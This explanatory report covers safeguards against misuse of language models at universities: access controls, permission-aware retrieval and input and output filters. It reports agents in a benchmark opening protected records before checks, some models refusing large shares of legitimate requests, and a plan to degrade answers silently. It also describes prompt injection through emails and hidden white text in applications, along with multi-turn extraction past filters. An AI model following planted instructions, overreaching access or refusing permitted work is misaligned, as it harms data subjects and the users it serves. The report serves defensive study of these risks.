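# Safeguards against misuse of language models inside universities and other institutions

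## What institutions deploy and how it is misused

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Universities, hospitals, government agencies and companies now provide these models to their staff and students, who use them to draft email, summarise long documents, write code and look up the institution's rules. Some of these users misuse the models, out of malice or haste, and outsiders sometimes gain access. A safeguard is any measure that reduces such misuse or the harm from it, such as a program that blocks certain requests, a clause in a supplier's contract, or a rule about who may have an account.

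The safeguards an institution can choose depend a good deal on how it obtained the model, because that determines which parts of the system its staff can change.

### Three forms of deployment

The simplest option is to buy licences for a finished chat product, such as ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to universities. The vendor trains and runs the model and builds the filters. The institution connects its own sign-in system, chooses from the available settings and negotiates a contract. Every conversation goes to the vendor, so data protection depends largely on that contract. Under UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services*, users at that University of California (UC) campus consent to UC and OpenAI storing their prompts and the responses, but OpenAI does not use this material to improve its models. An institution can also have separate workspaces for different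 groups of users. When the University of Southern California (USC) introduced ChatGPT Edu in spring 2026, it planned a workspace for its medical staff that complies with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, according to USC's *Faculty Guidance*.

Other institutions write their own chat interface and rent the model from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. The interface sends each request over an API, a channel through which one program calls another. The model's developer still controls the training, and the cloud provider may apply its own filters, but the institution can also add filters and keep logs because everything passes through software it wrote. UC San Francisco (UCSF), a health-sciences campus, has a service of this kind called Versa, but has since given up the chat interface. Joe Bengfort, the campus's chief information officer,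 announced in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Coming to UCSF in Early 2026* that about 9,000 users of Versa Chat would move to a licensed ChatGPT product. UCSF kept the Versa API, which gives programmers access to models from several developers through AWS and Azure.

An institution can also run a model on its own machines if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. UC San Diego does this at its supercomputer centre, where requests, attached material and answers stay inside an environment that UC manages and never reach the model's developer. The institution owns the filters and logs, but there are no filters until somebody installs them. It took no part in the original training, but it can fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples.

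| | Licensed chat product | Cloud model behind the institution's interface | Open-weight model on the institution's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Vendor | Model's developer | Original developer; the institution can fine-tune |
| Filters | Vendor, with some settings for administrators | Cloud provider, plus whatever the institution adds | Institution |
| Logs | Vendor; the contract determines what the institution sees | Institution at its interface; the cloud provider may keep its own | Institution |
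| Data | Goes to the vendor under contract | Goes to the cloud provider under contract | Stays with the institution |

Fine-tuning a model removes the controls inside it, though controls on the platform around it can survive, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). The paper assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use, and distinguishes four parties who might defeat them: the developer, the deployer who serves the model to others, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Fifteen of the mechanisms already rest on technology that major vendors run in production, but this readiness holds only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate capability. The ratings are mostly one author's judgement (a second rater checked seven of them) and draw on commercial providers. A university that hosts its own model can't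 assume the ratings apply, since it has to build whatever the vendor would have built.

Many campuses run several forms of deployment at once, and users may not notice which one they are using. UC San Diego sends requests through a single gateway, which forwards them to a cloud provider or a model on campus, depending on the data. The university cautions that the gateway "does not approve what data a service may send through it". In its privacy notice for TritonGPT, the campus assistant, the university says that no data leaves its supported infrastructure, and in the next sentence that some assistants may call commercial services such as Azure. The two statements are compatible if "supported" includes cloud providers under contract, but a hurried reader could easily take the first to mean that all data stays on campus.

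### One product or many: the two California systems

California State University (CSU), a system of 22 universities, licensed one product for everybody. It signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in 2025 without competitive bidding and has since renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to WYSU's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). CSU expects the number of users to grow from 500,000 to 675,000 under the new contract, which also gives students free access for up to a year after they graduate. With 675,000 users, the price is about $1.60 per user per month, compared with the $8 the nearest competitor asked. CSU lists data privacy first among its reasons for renewing, followed by continuity for people who already rely on the tool.

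Until very recently, the University of California let its campuses choose their own AI products. Its *OpenAI* (2024) procurement notice describes a systemwide agreement, in effect from June 2024, that requires users to receive a standard set of terms. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* reports that the campus renewed licences for its faculty and staff at $144 a year, down from $240. San Diego built TritonGPT, and UCLA gave its students Google's Gemini. Farzan (2026), in *CSU went all-in on AI*, reported that on 18 September 2026 UC still had neither a single systemwide AI product nor mandatory rules for AI.

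On 19 November 2026, the University of California (UC) announced a one-year, $1.2 million systemwide deal with OpenAI, starting on 1 December, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the deal covers all students and faculty. Susannah Scott, chair of UC's Academic Council, wrote on 20 November that the purchase was final but that "critical questions about campus deployments remain". But a UC spokesperson said in inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) that the purchasing amendment was not final. The previous contract set a minimum of $10 per user per month, at which $1.2 million would pay for only 10,000 people for a year, so the new terms must be very different.

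UC now has a common product, but its campuses already have systems with their own interfaces and rules. The state's public colleges are also looking at alternatives to buying. The California Community Colleges have asked the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and UC is considering something similar, inewsource reported. Supporters say this would cost less and put data at less risk.

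### The path of a request

UC San Diego publishes an outline of how its TritonGPT system processes a request. With small changes, the outline would describe the systems at most institutions. Suppose an adviser there asks TritonGPT to summarise a student's appeal over a lost grant and name the campus policy that applies.

The adviser first signs in with a campus account, so the system can check who they are and what they may use. Access usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means each user, program or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. TritonGPT then passes the request to the gateway. Programs that call the gateway directly use an API key, a long secret string that works much like a password. UC San Diego ties each key to particular models and usage limits.

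An input filter can inspect a request before it reaches the model. It is one kind of guardrail, a technical check between user and model, or between model and tools, that can allow, change or block what passes. Some filters search for fixed patterns, such as identity numbers. Others rely on a guard model, which engineers have trained or instructed to judge whether a request or an answer breaks a policy. Every filter makes two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of permitted messages it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of forbidden messages it misses. UC San Diego's *Triton AI Developer API* offers campus programmers a classifier that marks sensitive text and a way to check requests against a policy. Programmers still have to build these into their applications and decide how to handle whatever is flagged.

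To name the right policy, the system may then need to look up campus documents and give them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search should return only documents that this adviser may read, and the system should screen them for text that an outsider has planted. The model then writes its answer. Developers usually build a safeguard into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model gives the forbidden answer anyway.

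If the adviser had also asked for a meeting with the student, the model would have had to call a calendar program. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, to carry out a task. A guardrail between the model and the tool can block a call or hold it until a person approves it. UC San Diego offers such a pause in its service for automated workflows, but only before actions that the workflow's builder selects. An output filter then inspects the answer before the adviser sees it. The adviser's own reading is the final check and the easiest to skip. The system can log every stage, recording who asked for what and what followed.

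With a licensed product, the institution controls the two ends of this path and any documents or tools it connects. The vendor controls most of the checks in between.

### Kinds of misuse

For every kind of misuse, the user's intent affects which safeguards work. A warning will usually stop a careless user from pasting a class list into the wrong window, but a deliberate misuser rewords the request and tries again. A safeguard's success with careless users is therefore poor evidence that it will stop determined ones.

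The clearest case of deliberate misuse is an authorised user making a harmful request, such as a student who wants a convincing fake login page to collect classmates' passwords, or an employee who wants help with anonymous threats to a colleague. Requiring sign-in does not stop these users, because they are entitled to accounts, but it does link their requests to their names. UC Davis also forbids some abuses that mainly hurt the vendor, including attempts to extract the model or use its answers to develop competing models.

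Employees can disclose protected data without bad intent. A payroll clerk might paste a spreadsheet of salaries and bank details into a chatbot to repair a formula. UC sorts its data into four protection levels, from P1, the least sensitive, to P4. In terms dating from July 2025 or earlier, UC Davis allowed OpenAI's services for data up to P2 and prohibited confidential medical information. UCOP, the system's head office, approves its own ChatGPT Edu for P1 to P3 and requires special permission for P4. Because limits differ within the university, even for products from the same vendor, an employee who changes offices or consults the wrong page can break the rules in good faith. A chatbot can also expose protected data to its user if its RAG search ignores permissions, so that an innocent question may return somebody's disciplinary file.

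Accounts and keys are usually stolen when one person is careless and another takes advantage. For example, a doctoral student might publish analysis code without removing the laboratory's API key. A stranger who finds the key can then run up the bill and send requests that are logged under the laboratory's name. UC Davis bans users from buying, selling or transferring keys, which covers a student who lends one to a friend but not the stranger, who never agreed to the terms. San Diego limits spending on each key, which at least caps the financial loss.

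Outsiders without an account can also steer a model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads and may follow. UCOP already lets staff connect Outlook to ChatGPT, which can then search and summarise their mail, draft replies, and create or update meetings. Anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into that mailbox. San Diego's automated workflows can start when an email arrives, so the text may reach a model before anyone has read it. *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a survey report published in January 2026 by the university technology association EDUCAUSE, found that 6% of respondents had used AI to screen applications. An applicant for admission could add a line in white type on a white page telling the model to rate them highly, and a member of staff could upload the file in good faith without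 noticing it.

Use for an unapproved purpose is harder to identify, since the request may be harmless. An office might get permission to draft letters with a chatbot and a year later be using it to rank scholarship applicants, though no one has checked whether the rankings are fair. Coursework raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale. CSU gave everyone the same tool, but the rules for using it vary by class. In CSU's *Ahead of The Curve Summary* (2026), 18% of faculty respondents forbade AI in class, about 22% discouraged it, about 19% encouraged it and 6% required it. A request to outline an essay on the French Revolution may therefore be cheating in one class and homework in the next, and no filter can distinguish the two from the words alone. One student complained, in Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI*, that the professors' differing approaches were "kind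 of conflicting".

University employees seem to worry more about mishandled data than about attackers. When EDUCAUSE asked them to pick the most urgent risks of AI at work, 51% chose insufficient data protection, 45% chose violations of privacy and security laws, and 19% chose outsourced and automated hacking. These figures reflect opinions, not recorded incidents.

### What is particular to universities

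A company can often require staff to use company laptops on the company network. A university also serves students on personal devices in halls of residence, visiting scholars, and library users who aren't employees, so a connection from campus is weak evidence of who is connecting. A large share of account holders also changes each year, and short courses, summer schools and temporary research posts add to the turnover. CSU's decision to extend access for up to a year after graduation helps students looking for work, but it also leaves many accounts whose owners have left campus and may not notice that somebody else is using them.

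Universities also hold unusual data. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts the disclosure of student records, and ordinary tasks like writing a reference or answering a grade complaint can involve them. A university with a hospital holds patient records too, which fall under a different law.

Research is the most awkward case for filters. A virologist may need to ask how a pathogen spreads, a computer security class may need working attack code, and a historian of extremism may need a close reading of propaganda. A filter built for the general public will tend to block all three, which raises its false positive rate where the university's work is most specialised. If the filter is loosened for everyone, it will also pass the same questions from somebody with bad intentions. The institution knows things that an outside vendor does not, such as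 who belongs to which laboratory and which projects have ethical approval. It could in principle use this information to set different limits for different people, but only if the product supports this.

### Use and awareness of the rules

In an EDUCAUSE survey, 94% of respondents had used AI for work in the previous six months, but only 54% knew of any policy or guideline for such use. EDUCAUSE and three partner organisations emailed the questionnaire between 29 September and 13 October 2025 and received 1,960 usable responses. The respondents were employees, mostly American, and the sample leans heavily towards administration: 39% were managers or directors, 16% executives and 12% faculty. No one was surveyed as a student.

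The other 46% may have missed an existing policy or may work at an institution without one. EDUCAUSE considers the second explanation more likely at many institutions, because 38% of executive leaders and 30% of cybersecurity and privacy professionals were also unaware of any policy, and these are the people who would be expected to write one. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cybersecurity and privacy staff made up 2% of the sample, roughly forty people, so the 30% is about a dozen people. An executive at a large university may also not know what another office has issued.

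The share of institutions with an acceptable-use policy covering AI rose from 23% in 2024 to 39% in 2025, according to earlier EDUCAUSE research cited in EdTech Magazine's *An Overview of AI Governance in Education* (2026). Only 9% of respondents thought their institution's cybersecurity and privacy policies were adequate for the risks of AI. Policies on AI at work are seldom strict. In the newer survey, 47% of respondents who had one called it permissive and 30% called it neutral.

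The absence of rules does not seem to deter people from using AI. Only 15 of the roughly 100 respondents who had not used AI for work gave uncertainty about policy as a reason. The best figures for students come from CSU, which surveyed more than 94,000 students, faculty and staff and found that 95% had used at least one AI tool. A little over half of students and nearly two-thirds of staff use them regularly.

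Much of this activity happens outside the systems described above. In EDUCAUSE's survey, 56% of respondents had used AI tools in their work that their institution did not provide. This is close to shadow AI, the use of AI tools by staff or students for the institution's work without its approval, but a university may permit a tool that it does not pay for. Such tools may never have had a safety review, in which an institution assesses a system's risks and protections, covering security, privacy and harmful use, before or after launch. The institution's own filters and logs also do not cover them. Faculty have the most reason to use outside tools, as 23% said that their institution provided none of the AI tools they wanted for work, compared with 10% of respondents overall.

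## Access controls on users, models and data

An access control determines whether a person may use a given model with given data, and how much. It is based on facts the institution already holds, such as which office employs someone, rather than the wording of the request, so it is hard to bypass by rewording the request. However, it allows access to anyone with the right permissions, whatever they intend to do.

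The California Institute of Technology's *LLM Services Security & Governance Standards* (Caltech, 2026) took effect on 5 March 2026. They apply to faculty, staff, postdocs, students, contractors and service providers who use language models with Caltech data, and they cover fine-tuning, agents and data pipelines as well as chat. IMSS, the campus computing department, can revoke access, remove software or start disciplinary action against people who break the rules. The standards include no measurements, so they provide no evidence on whether such controls work.

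### Proving who the user is

Single sign-on gives a person one institutional login for many services. When a student opens the chatbot, it sends them to the university's login page, which checks their password and then a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. Requiring more than one kind of proof is called multi-factor login. The login page then sends the chatbot a signed statement of who the student is and which groups they belong to. Caltech requires multi-factor login for everyone and single sign-on wherever the service supports it.

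When logging in requires a code as well as a password, someone who has only a leaked password can't get in. With single sign-on, the university can cut off a departing user's access to every connected service by closing one account, although somebody still has to notice that the person has left.

Access by programs is harder to protect, because a program can't type in a code from a phone. Anyone who has an API key can often use it. Caltech reviews keys and access monthly, so a key that leaks just after a review could work for weeks unless someone notices the unusual traffic. A login identifies an authorised user who means harm but doesn't stop them.

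### Deciding which models a role may use

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as lecturer or payroll clerk, and gives each person the roles their job requires. Caltech separates roles for building and training models from roles for only using them, so someone who uses a chatbot to answer students' questions can't retrain it on personnel files.

Caltech also allows calls only to approved models. Its sample policy permits the Claude 3 family from the AI company Anthropic and blocks requests that don't come from a project with a Caltech tag. A list of approved models keeps researchers from sending data to a model that nobody at the university has assessed, but it goes out of date quickly. Claude 3 dates from 2024, and if nobody updates the list, people who want a newer model have a reason to use another service.

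Production services, which people rely on for daily work, run in different AWS accounts from research experiments. If a doctoral student's experiment leaks a credential, whoever finds it may get into the experiment but not into the admissions office's assistant. This separation does not stop someone with access to both accounts from copying data between them.

A user's role also indicates little about their purpose, so role-based access doesn't prevent unapproved uses. Caltech checks purpose in at least one area. Before any model processes data from research on human subjects, the project needs a data-use review by IMSS and approval from an institutional review board, which judges the ethics of such research.

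### Data classes, contracts and networks

Caltech's standard refers to four classes of data: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. This scheme was apparently unsettled when the standard appeared, because the standard also covers the case where Caltech has no formal classification. In that case, IMSS treats student records, patient data, export-controlled material and human-subjects data as Restricted, pending a committee's confirmation.

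The data's class determines where it may go. Caltech requires "primary" use of language models to run on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting them, or on another platform that IMSS has approved. Fine-tuning must take place on Amazon SageMaker or in another approved environment. Caltech bans public and unapproved tools for Confidential and Restricted data unless IMSS grants an exception. An exception requires extra protections, an end date, and the agreement of the research compliance officer and both chief officers for information and security. The rules are less clear for Internal data, because the ban doesn't cover it and the word "primary" in the general rule is open to interpretation.

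Caltech's *Guidance for the Responsible and Secure Use of Generative AI* lists information that people must keep out of consumer AI tools, including sensitive personnel information, unpublished research and confidential financial information. The reason is largely contractual. Caltech's *Guidelines for secure and ethical use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explain that the university has no agreement with the suppliers of most AI tools, so no security or privacy terms apply to them. No network setting at Caltech can enforce the ban on an employee's own phone, so it depends on people knowing the rule. The *Guidance* also warns that approval of a service does not extend to every kind of data or every connector, the add-ons that link a chatbot to email, files or databases.

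Where there is a contract, Caltech requires the supplier not to train its models on Caltech data and not to retain Confidential or Restricted data. A supplier that does not train on conversations could still store them for years, and a thief or a court order might reach them. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email, Microsoft promises not to train its foundation models on prompts, responses or the organisation's data. A customer would still need to ask about retention.

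Caltech also requires that requests containing its data travel over private connections to AWS, off the public internet, and that AWS store the data in encrypted form. Caltech controls the encryption keys, although an AWS service stores them. Someone who copies the stored files without permission to use the key cannot read them. These measures protect well against eavesdropping and theft, but the model still runs on Amazon's computers and must receive readable text. They also don't prevent most misuse by account holders, since a student's request for a phishing page travels over the same private connection as any other request.

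The detailed settings apply only to Bedrock and SageMaker. Caltech names Microsoft 365 Copilot among the services in scope, but does not make clear how a product that Microsoft hosts should meet the rule on private connections.

### Permission-aware retrieval

Data rules get harder to apply when a chatbot searches the institution's documents for itself. An ordinary search ranks documents by how well they match the question, and the best match for a question about salaries may well be the payroll file. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the remedy as a condition with two parts. For a user u and a question q, the system should return a document d only if

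relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. The second part does not depend on the question at all.

In practice this takes four steps:

1. When the system stores a document, it splits it into passages and attaches the document's access list to each one.
2. When a user asks a question, the system takes their identity and groups from the login.
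3. The search runs with that user's rights, so it considers only passages whose access lists include the user or one of their groups.
4. A second check removes any forbidden passage that has slipped through, and the model receives the rest.

Suppose a registrar and a student who has lost a grant both ask the university's chatbot, "Why do appeals over lost grants fail?"

| Document | Who may read it | Student's search | Registrar's search |
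|---|---|---|---|
| Published appeals policy | Everyone at the university | Found | Found |
| Letter rejecting this student's appeal | This student and the registry | Found | Found |
| Panel's private notes on the appeal | The registry | Excluded | Found |
| Another student's appeal file | That student and the registry | Excluded | Found |
| Counsellor's note about this student | The counselling service | Excluded | Excluded |

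The student gets an explanation based on the policy and their own letter. The registrar can get an account of why several appeals failed. The student can't use a jailbreak to extract the panel's notes, because the model never received them. But the registrar could also use the system to find the file of a neighbour's son out of curiosity, and nothing in the access list distinguishes that search from proper casework.

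*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to enforce access lists when a model retrieves documents. Filtering during the search is built into most document stores, but becomes brittle when policies are complicated, since a change may affect every passage. Separate collections for each group give the strongest isolation but multiply storage. Filtering after the search is the easiest to build and the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. The book's example, an insurance system, combines all three and uses separate collections only for the most restricted material.

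Filtering after the search is the weakest design, but OpenFGA, an open-source system for managing permissions, describes it as the most common approach and recommends it where the search returns a manageable number of candidates. With a large collection, it also makes the answers worse. If the system fetches the five best passages from the whole university and all five are forbidden, the student gets nothing, even if a permitted passage ranked sixth. Arceo and Narsing measured how often the relevant passage survived among five results. The score fell from 1.000 with 100 passages to 0.002 with 50,000. No data leaked, but a search that fails almost every time will put an administrator under pressure to loosen the filter.

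### How much leaks

Having permission checks at all makes the largest measured difference. Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, created 300 documents for three imaginary departments (finance, engineering and legal) and sent 300 questions from one department about another's business. Permission checks reduced the share of questions that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. They also tried 90 questions containing manipulative instructions, such as a claim to be someone else, and the checks reduced the share that retrieved forbidden material from 62–80% to zero. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a process that typically takes several seconds.

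These zeros call for some caution because the test used a mock login and artificial documents, and assumed that every document was labelled with its correct owner. A working filter should leak nothing under those conditions, so the result mainly confirms that the software does what its designers intended. The test is more useful for showing where the check should run. Leakage was also zero when the check ran in the user's own program, but a user could skip the check by altering that program. An institution therefore needs to run the check on its own server.

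Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, store documents and permissions in a single database instead of several systems, and report that this eliminated leakage between customers in a test with 50,000 documents. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protection for RAG systems, reports that leakage fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a difference of about two queries. The better argument for the design is that a single database has no second copy of the permissions that could become outdated.

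The survey also cites a much worse result, in which systems that search first and filter afterwards exposed forbidden passages in 86.1% of basic queries. This appears to contradict Arceo and Narsing, who found no leaks with a filter in that position, but the two results probably measure different events. A passage that the search fetches reaches the software around the model even if a filter removes it before the model reads it. Whether that matters depends on what else can receive it there, such as a log or another agent.

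Missing labels are a more ordinary danger. Liu and colleagues removed the access labels from 12.5% of documents and let the system treat unlabelled documents as open to all. The system then went back to copying protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. Treating unlabelled documents as closed would prevent this, but some people would complain that they can't find documents they are entitled to read. For student and patient records, those complaints are clearly better than exposing protected text.

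### Why checking the answer is too late

If an institution instead lets the model read everything and checks only its answers for secrets, it can miss leaks, because an answer does not carry the access lists of its sources. Data-loss prevention tools look for patterns such as identity numbers or medical terms. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that these tools can't determine whether an answer draws on files closed to the employee who receives it. For example, "the department will close in June" matches no such pattern, whether it is public knowledge or highly confidential.

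Liu and colleagues tested an output filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. Copying of long passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, Qwen3-8B. After a single question the figure was only 3.3%, so a test with one attempt would have missed most of the leakage.

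Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Restricting search no longer protects personnel files once a model has been trained on them, because the model may reveal their content in paraphrase. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. To apply the rule, they draw a graph with documents on one side and people on the other, and a line wherever a person may read a document. A model's users and training documents satisfy the rule if a line connects every user to every document, a structure mathematicians call a biclique.

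Letting more people use a model can reduce the number of documents it may be trained on. A model for the whole university can learn only from documents that everyone may read, while a model trained on the registry's files must be restricted to the registry. A biclique is a set of users and documents in which every user may read every document. Finding the one with the most user-document pairs is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues therefore start with the group of users on each distinct access list, collect all the documents that group may read, add anyone else who may read all of them, and choose the best result. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's files.

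They apply the same reasoning to conversations. If Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the assistant should use only documents that both of them are allowed to read. If it checked only Alice's access rights, it could put her confidential files into a message to him.

### Leaving the decision to the model

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) puts a fixed gate in front of the model instead of giving the model the access policy and letting it work out who may see what. The gate permits or denies each document without reading the request. The evidence favours this design. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted, and more recent models still make serious mistakes.

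*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 configurations of models as agents in simulated companies. Each of the 100 tasks had two versions with the same request but different underlying records, which made the request permitted in one and forbidden in the other. In one scenario, an employee asks the agent to pay a new recipient. The agent should confirm that the company has verified the recipient before opening the confidential bank details. A model passed only if it did the permitted work and caused no harm in the forbidden version.

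The best configuration passed 59.8% of the pairs. Across all models, 78.3% of violations involved opening protected records too early, and 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. For example, an agent might read the bank details before correctly refusing the payment. The two Gemini 4 configurations opened records too early in about a third of forbidden cases, while the two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did so but refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

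Zhao and Lin selected the 100 tasks partly because models found them hard, so 59.8% is not an estimate of the success rate in an ordinary office. On twelve tasks from a separate set, telling the agents which checks to make, without revealing the results, raised success to between 97% and 100% for all four models tested. Institutions should write such checks into an agent's instructions. But even these models needed to be told which checks to make, and Zhao and Lin regard the model's judgement as one layer alongside technical enforcement.

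### Files already shared too widely

Permission-aware retrieval enforces existing permissions, even those set by mistake. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Copilot gives nobody new rights, but a folder of personnel documents shared with the entire organisation may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody browsed to it, and Copilot will find it as soon as an employee asks a matching question. An attacker with one stolen account can find it just as easily.

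In the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot, some participants reached documents they should not have been able to open, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*. One agency's representative blamed poor management of SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, and said that it was "not a Copilot issue". That diagnosis is correct, but an institution still needs to repair its permissions before it switches the assistant on. Microsoft advises scanning for broadly shared and unlabelled files, starting with the most sensitive sites, then tightening permissions and removing old ones. It recommends repeating this because new files and sharing links accumulate.

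Administrators can also block the assistant from processing certain files, even for people allowed to read them. Microsoft 365 customers, for example, can set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing any email or document with a Confidential label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, which attributed the fault to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) also quotes the advisory and adds that sent messages presumably contained whole threads, including incoming mail.

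Microsoft says nobody saw a message they could not already open (CPO Magazine, 2026). If so, the access permissions held and only the label rule failed. That limits the harm considerably, but it will not reassure a hospital or law office that used the label to keep certain messages away from an AI system. Office365ITPros observes that checking a confidential message in Sent Items looks like an easy test to run before release. Customers can run the same test. Office365ITPros did so after the repair by labelling an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about the project, and the rule withheld the content. An institution could repeat this test every month in each folder that matters.

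### Capping volume

A quota limits how many requests a person or API key may send, or how much text the model may process for them, in a given period. When the quota runs out, the system refuses further requests. This limits the cost of a stolen key, slows anyone trying to copy a whole document collection one question at a time, and keeps a faulty program from spending a department's budget overnight.

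Caltech's standard requires alerts for sudden surges in use and a monthly check of costs, but it sets no quotas. The alerts and checks can help staff notice a problem but do not stop it by themselves. UC San Diego's limits on each key are stronger in this respect.

Quotas do little against misuse that needs only a few requests, because no usable quota is that low. An employee can obtain a threatening letter with one request, and the attacker in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed three to recover almost half the hidden facts. Researchers who process thousands of documents need far more requests than the average user, so a single limit would either obstruct them or leave everyone else almost unlimited. Institutions would do better to set quotas by role and let projects apply for larger ones.

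### Fewer restrictions for verified users

Access controls can also govern what a model will discuss. In a verified-user scheme, people who have passed a check face fewer restrictions than the general public. A virologist, for example, would show who she is, which laboratory employs her and which approved project she needs the answers for. The university would then add a role to her account, and the filters would be looser when she signed in under that role. Her students would keep the ordinary settings unless they were verified too.

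Caltech has parts of such a scheme. It offers research pilots "reduced friction" in separate accounts, where they must still use private connections, Caltech's encryption keys and a supplier that does not train on their prompts. It requires safety filters for production assistants but does not list them among the conditions for pilots, so a security laboratory could apparently work without them. Caltech does not describe a way to loosen the filters for a named person on the ordinary campus chatbot, but its procedure for exceptions would be a good model, because each exception has named approvers and an end date.

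Approval for a researcher to use an account with fewer restrictions should cover a particular project and a limited set of topics, and end with the project. The end date matters because the researcher may change projects or leave, and because such an account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. With a licensed chat product, the vendor would also have to agree to loosen its filters.

It is harder to tell how often verified users abuse the extra freedom, because research on attacks has concentrated on outsiders. Only 16 of the 118 studies in Liu and colleagues' survey considered an authorised user as the attacker. A university would do well to start such a scheme with a few laboratories whose work the ordinary filters demonstrably block.

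## How input and output filters work

Unlike access controls, filters examine what an authorised user types. In most filters, a rule or a guard model scores the message, a threshold determines the action for that score, and the system logs the event. The system may allow the message, mask part of it, block it, or send it for a more careful check.

### From a score to an action

Caltech requires its production assistants to run Bedrock Guardrails, the filter service that AWS offers with Bedrock. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service checks each request against every filter the customer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If a filter finds a violation, the user gets a message that the customer wrote in advance, and the customer pays for the check but not for the model. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the service checks that too. It then returns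 the answer unchanged, masks part of it, or replaces it with the prepared message. Blocking an answer costs more than blocking a request, because the customer also pays for the text the model wrote.

Many guard models produce a score between 0 and 1. If s(x) is the score of message x, the filter acts when

s(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold. A lower τ catches more forbidden messages but also stops more permitted ones, so it reduces the false negative rate at the price of a higher false positive rate.

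Bedrock's content filters use four confidence levels (none, low, medium and high) instead of a number, and the customer chooses a "filter strength" instead of τ. Suppose a student asks for help with an angry message to a flatmate, and the service detects violence with medium confidence. The request passes at low strength, which blocks only high-confidence detections, but is blocked at medium or high strength. Administrators can easily misread these labels, because "high" strength blocks even low-confidence detections, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

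Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set the thresholds for a filter at Anthropic by first fixing limits on how many harmless messages it could refuse. They then tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within those limits. A university could do the same with its own messages, but only if its product returns scores. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, point out that some commercial APIs return none, so their customers can't calculate how error rates would change at another threshold.

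Amazon Bedrock customers can test a filter before they enforce it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the filter reports what it finds but doesn't block or change the message. A university could run a new filter in this mode for two weeks and read a sample of the flagged messages before turning on blocking. It would need to repeat the trial occasionally because AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters.

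Some systems answer a flagged request with a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, when a request raises concerns about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. For requests about developing advanced AI models, the company first planned to make answers less effective without telling the user, according to the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Willison also reported that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made this safeguard visible too. The complaint was justified, because a researcher who isn't told that an answer has been made worse may rely on it, whereas a refusal would let them appeal or go elsewhere.

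Logs can expose sensitive text that the filters block or mask. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs if the customer has enabled them. The logs also keep the original text of masked requests. If a payroll clerk pastes in a spreadsheet of bank details, the filter may hide every account number from the model while the log stores them all. The institution therefore has to protect the log as carefully as the payroll file, or mask the log separately.

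### Word lists, detectors and guard models

The simplest filters look for exact words. *Content filters in Guardrails*, documentation from the data-software company Cloudera, has a sample list that blocks "CONFIDENTIAL" in capitals and masks "api_key". Pattern filters are slightly more flexible. They use regular expressions, which describe the format of a piece of text, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in an American Social Security number. Both kinds are fast and predictable, and an administrator can always find out why one stopped a message.

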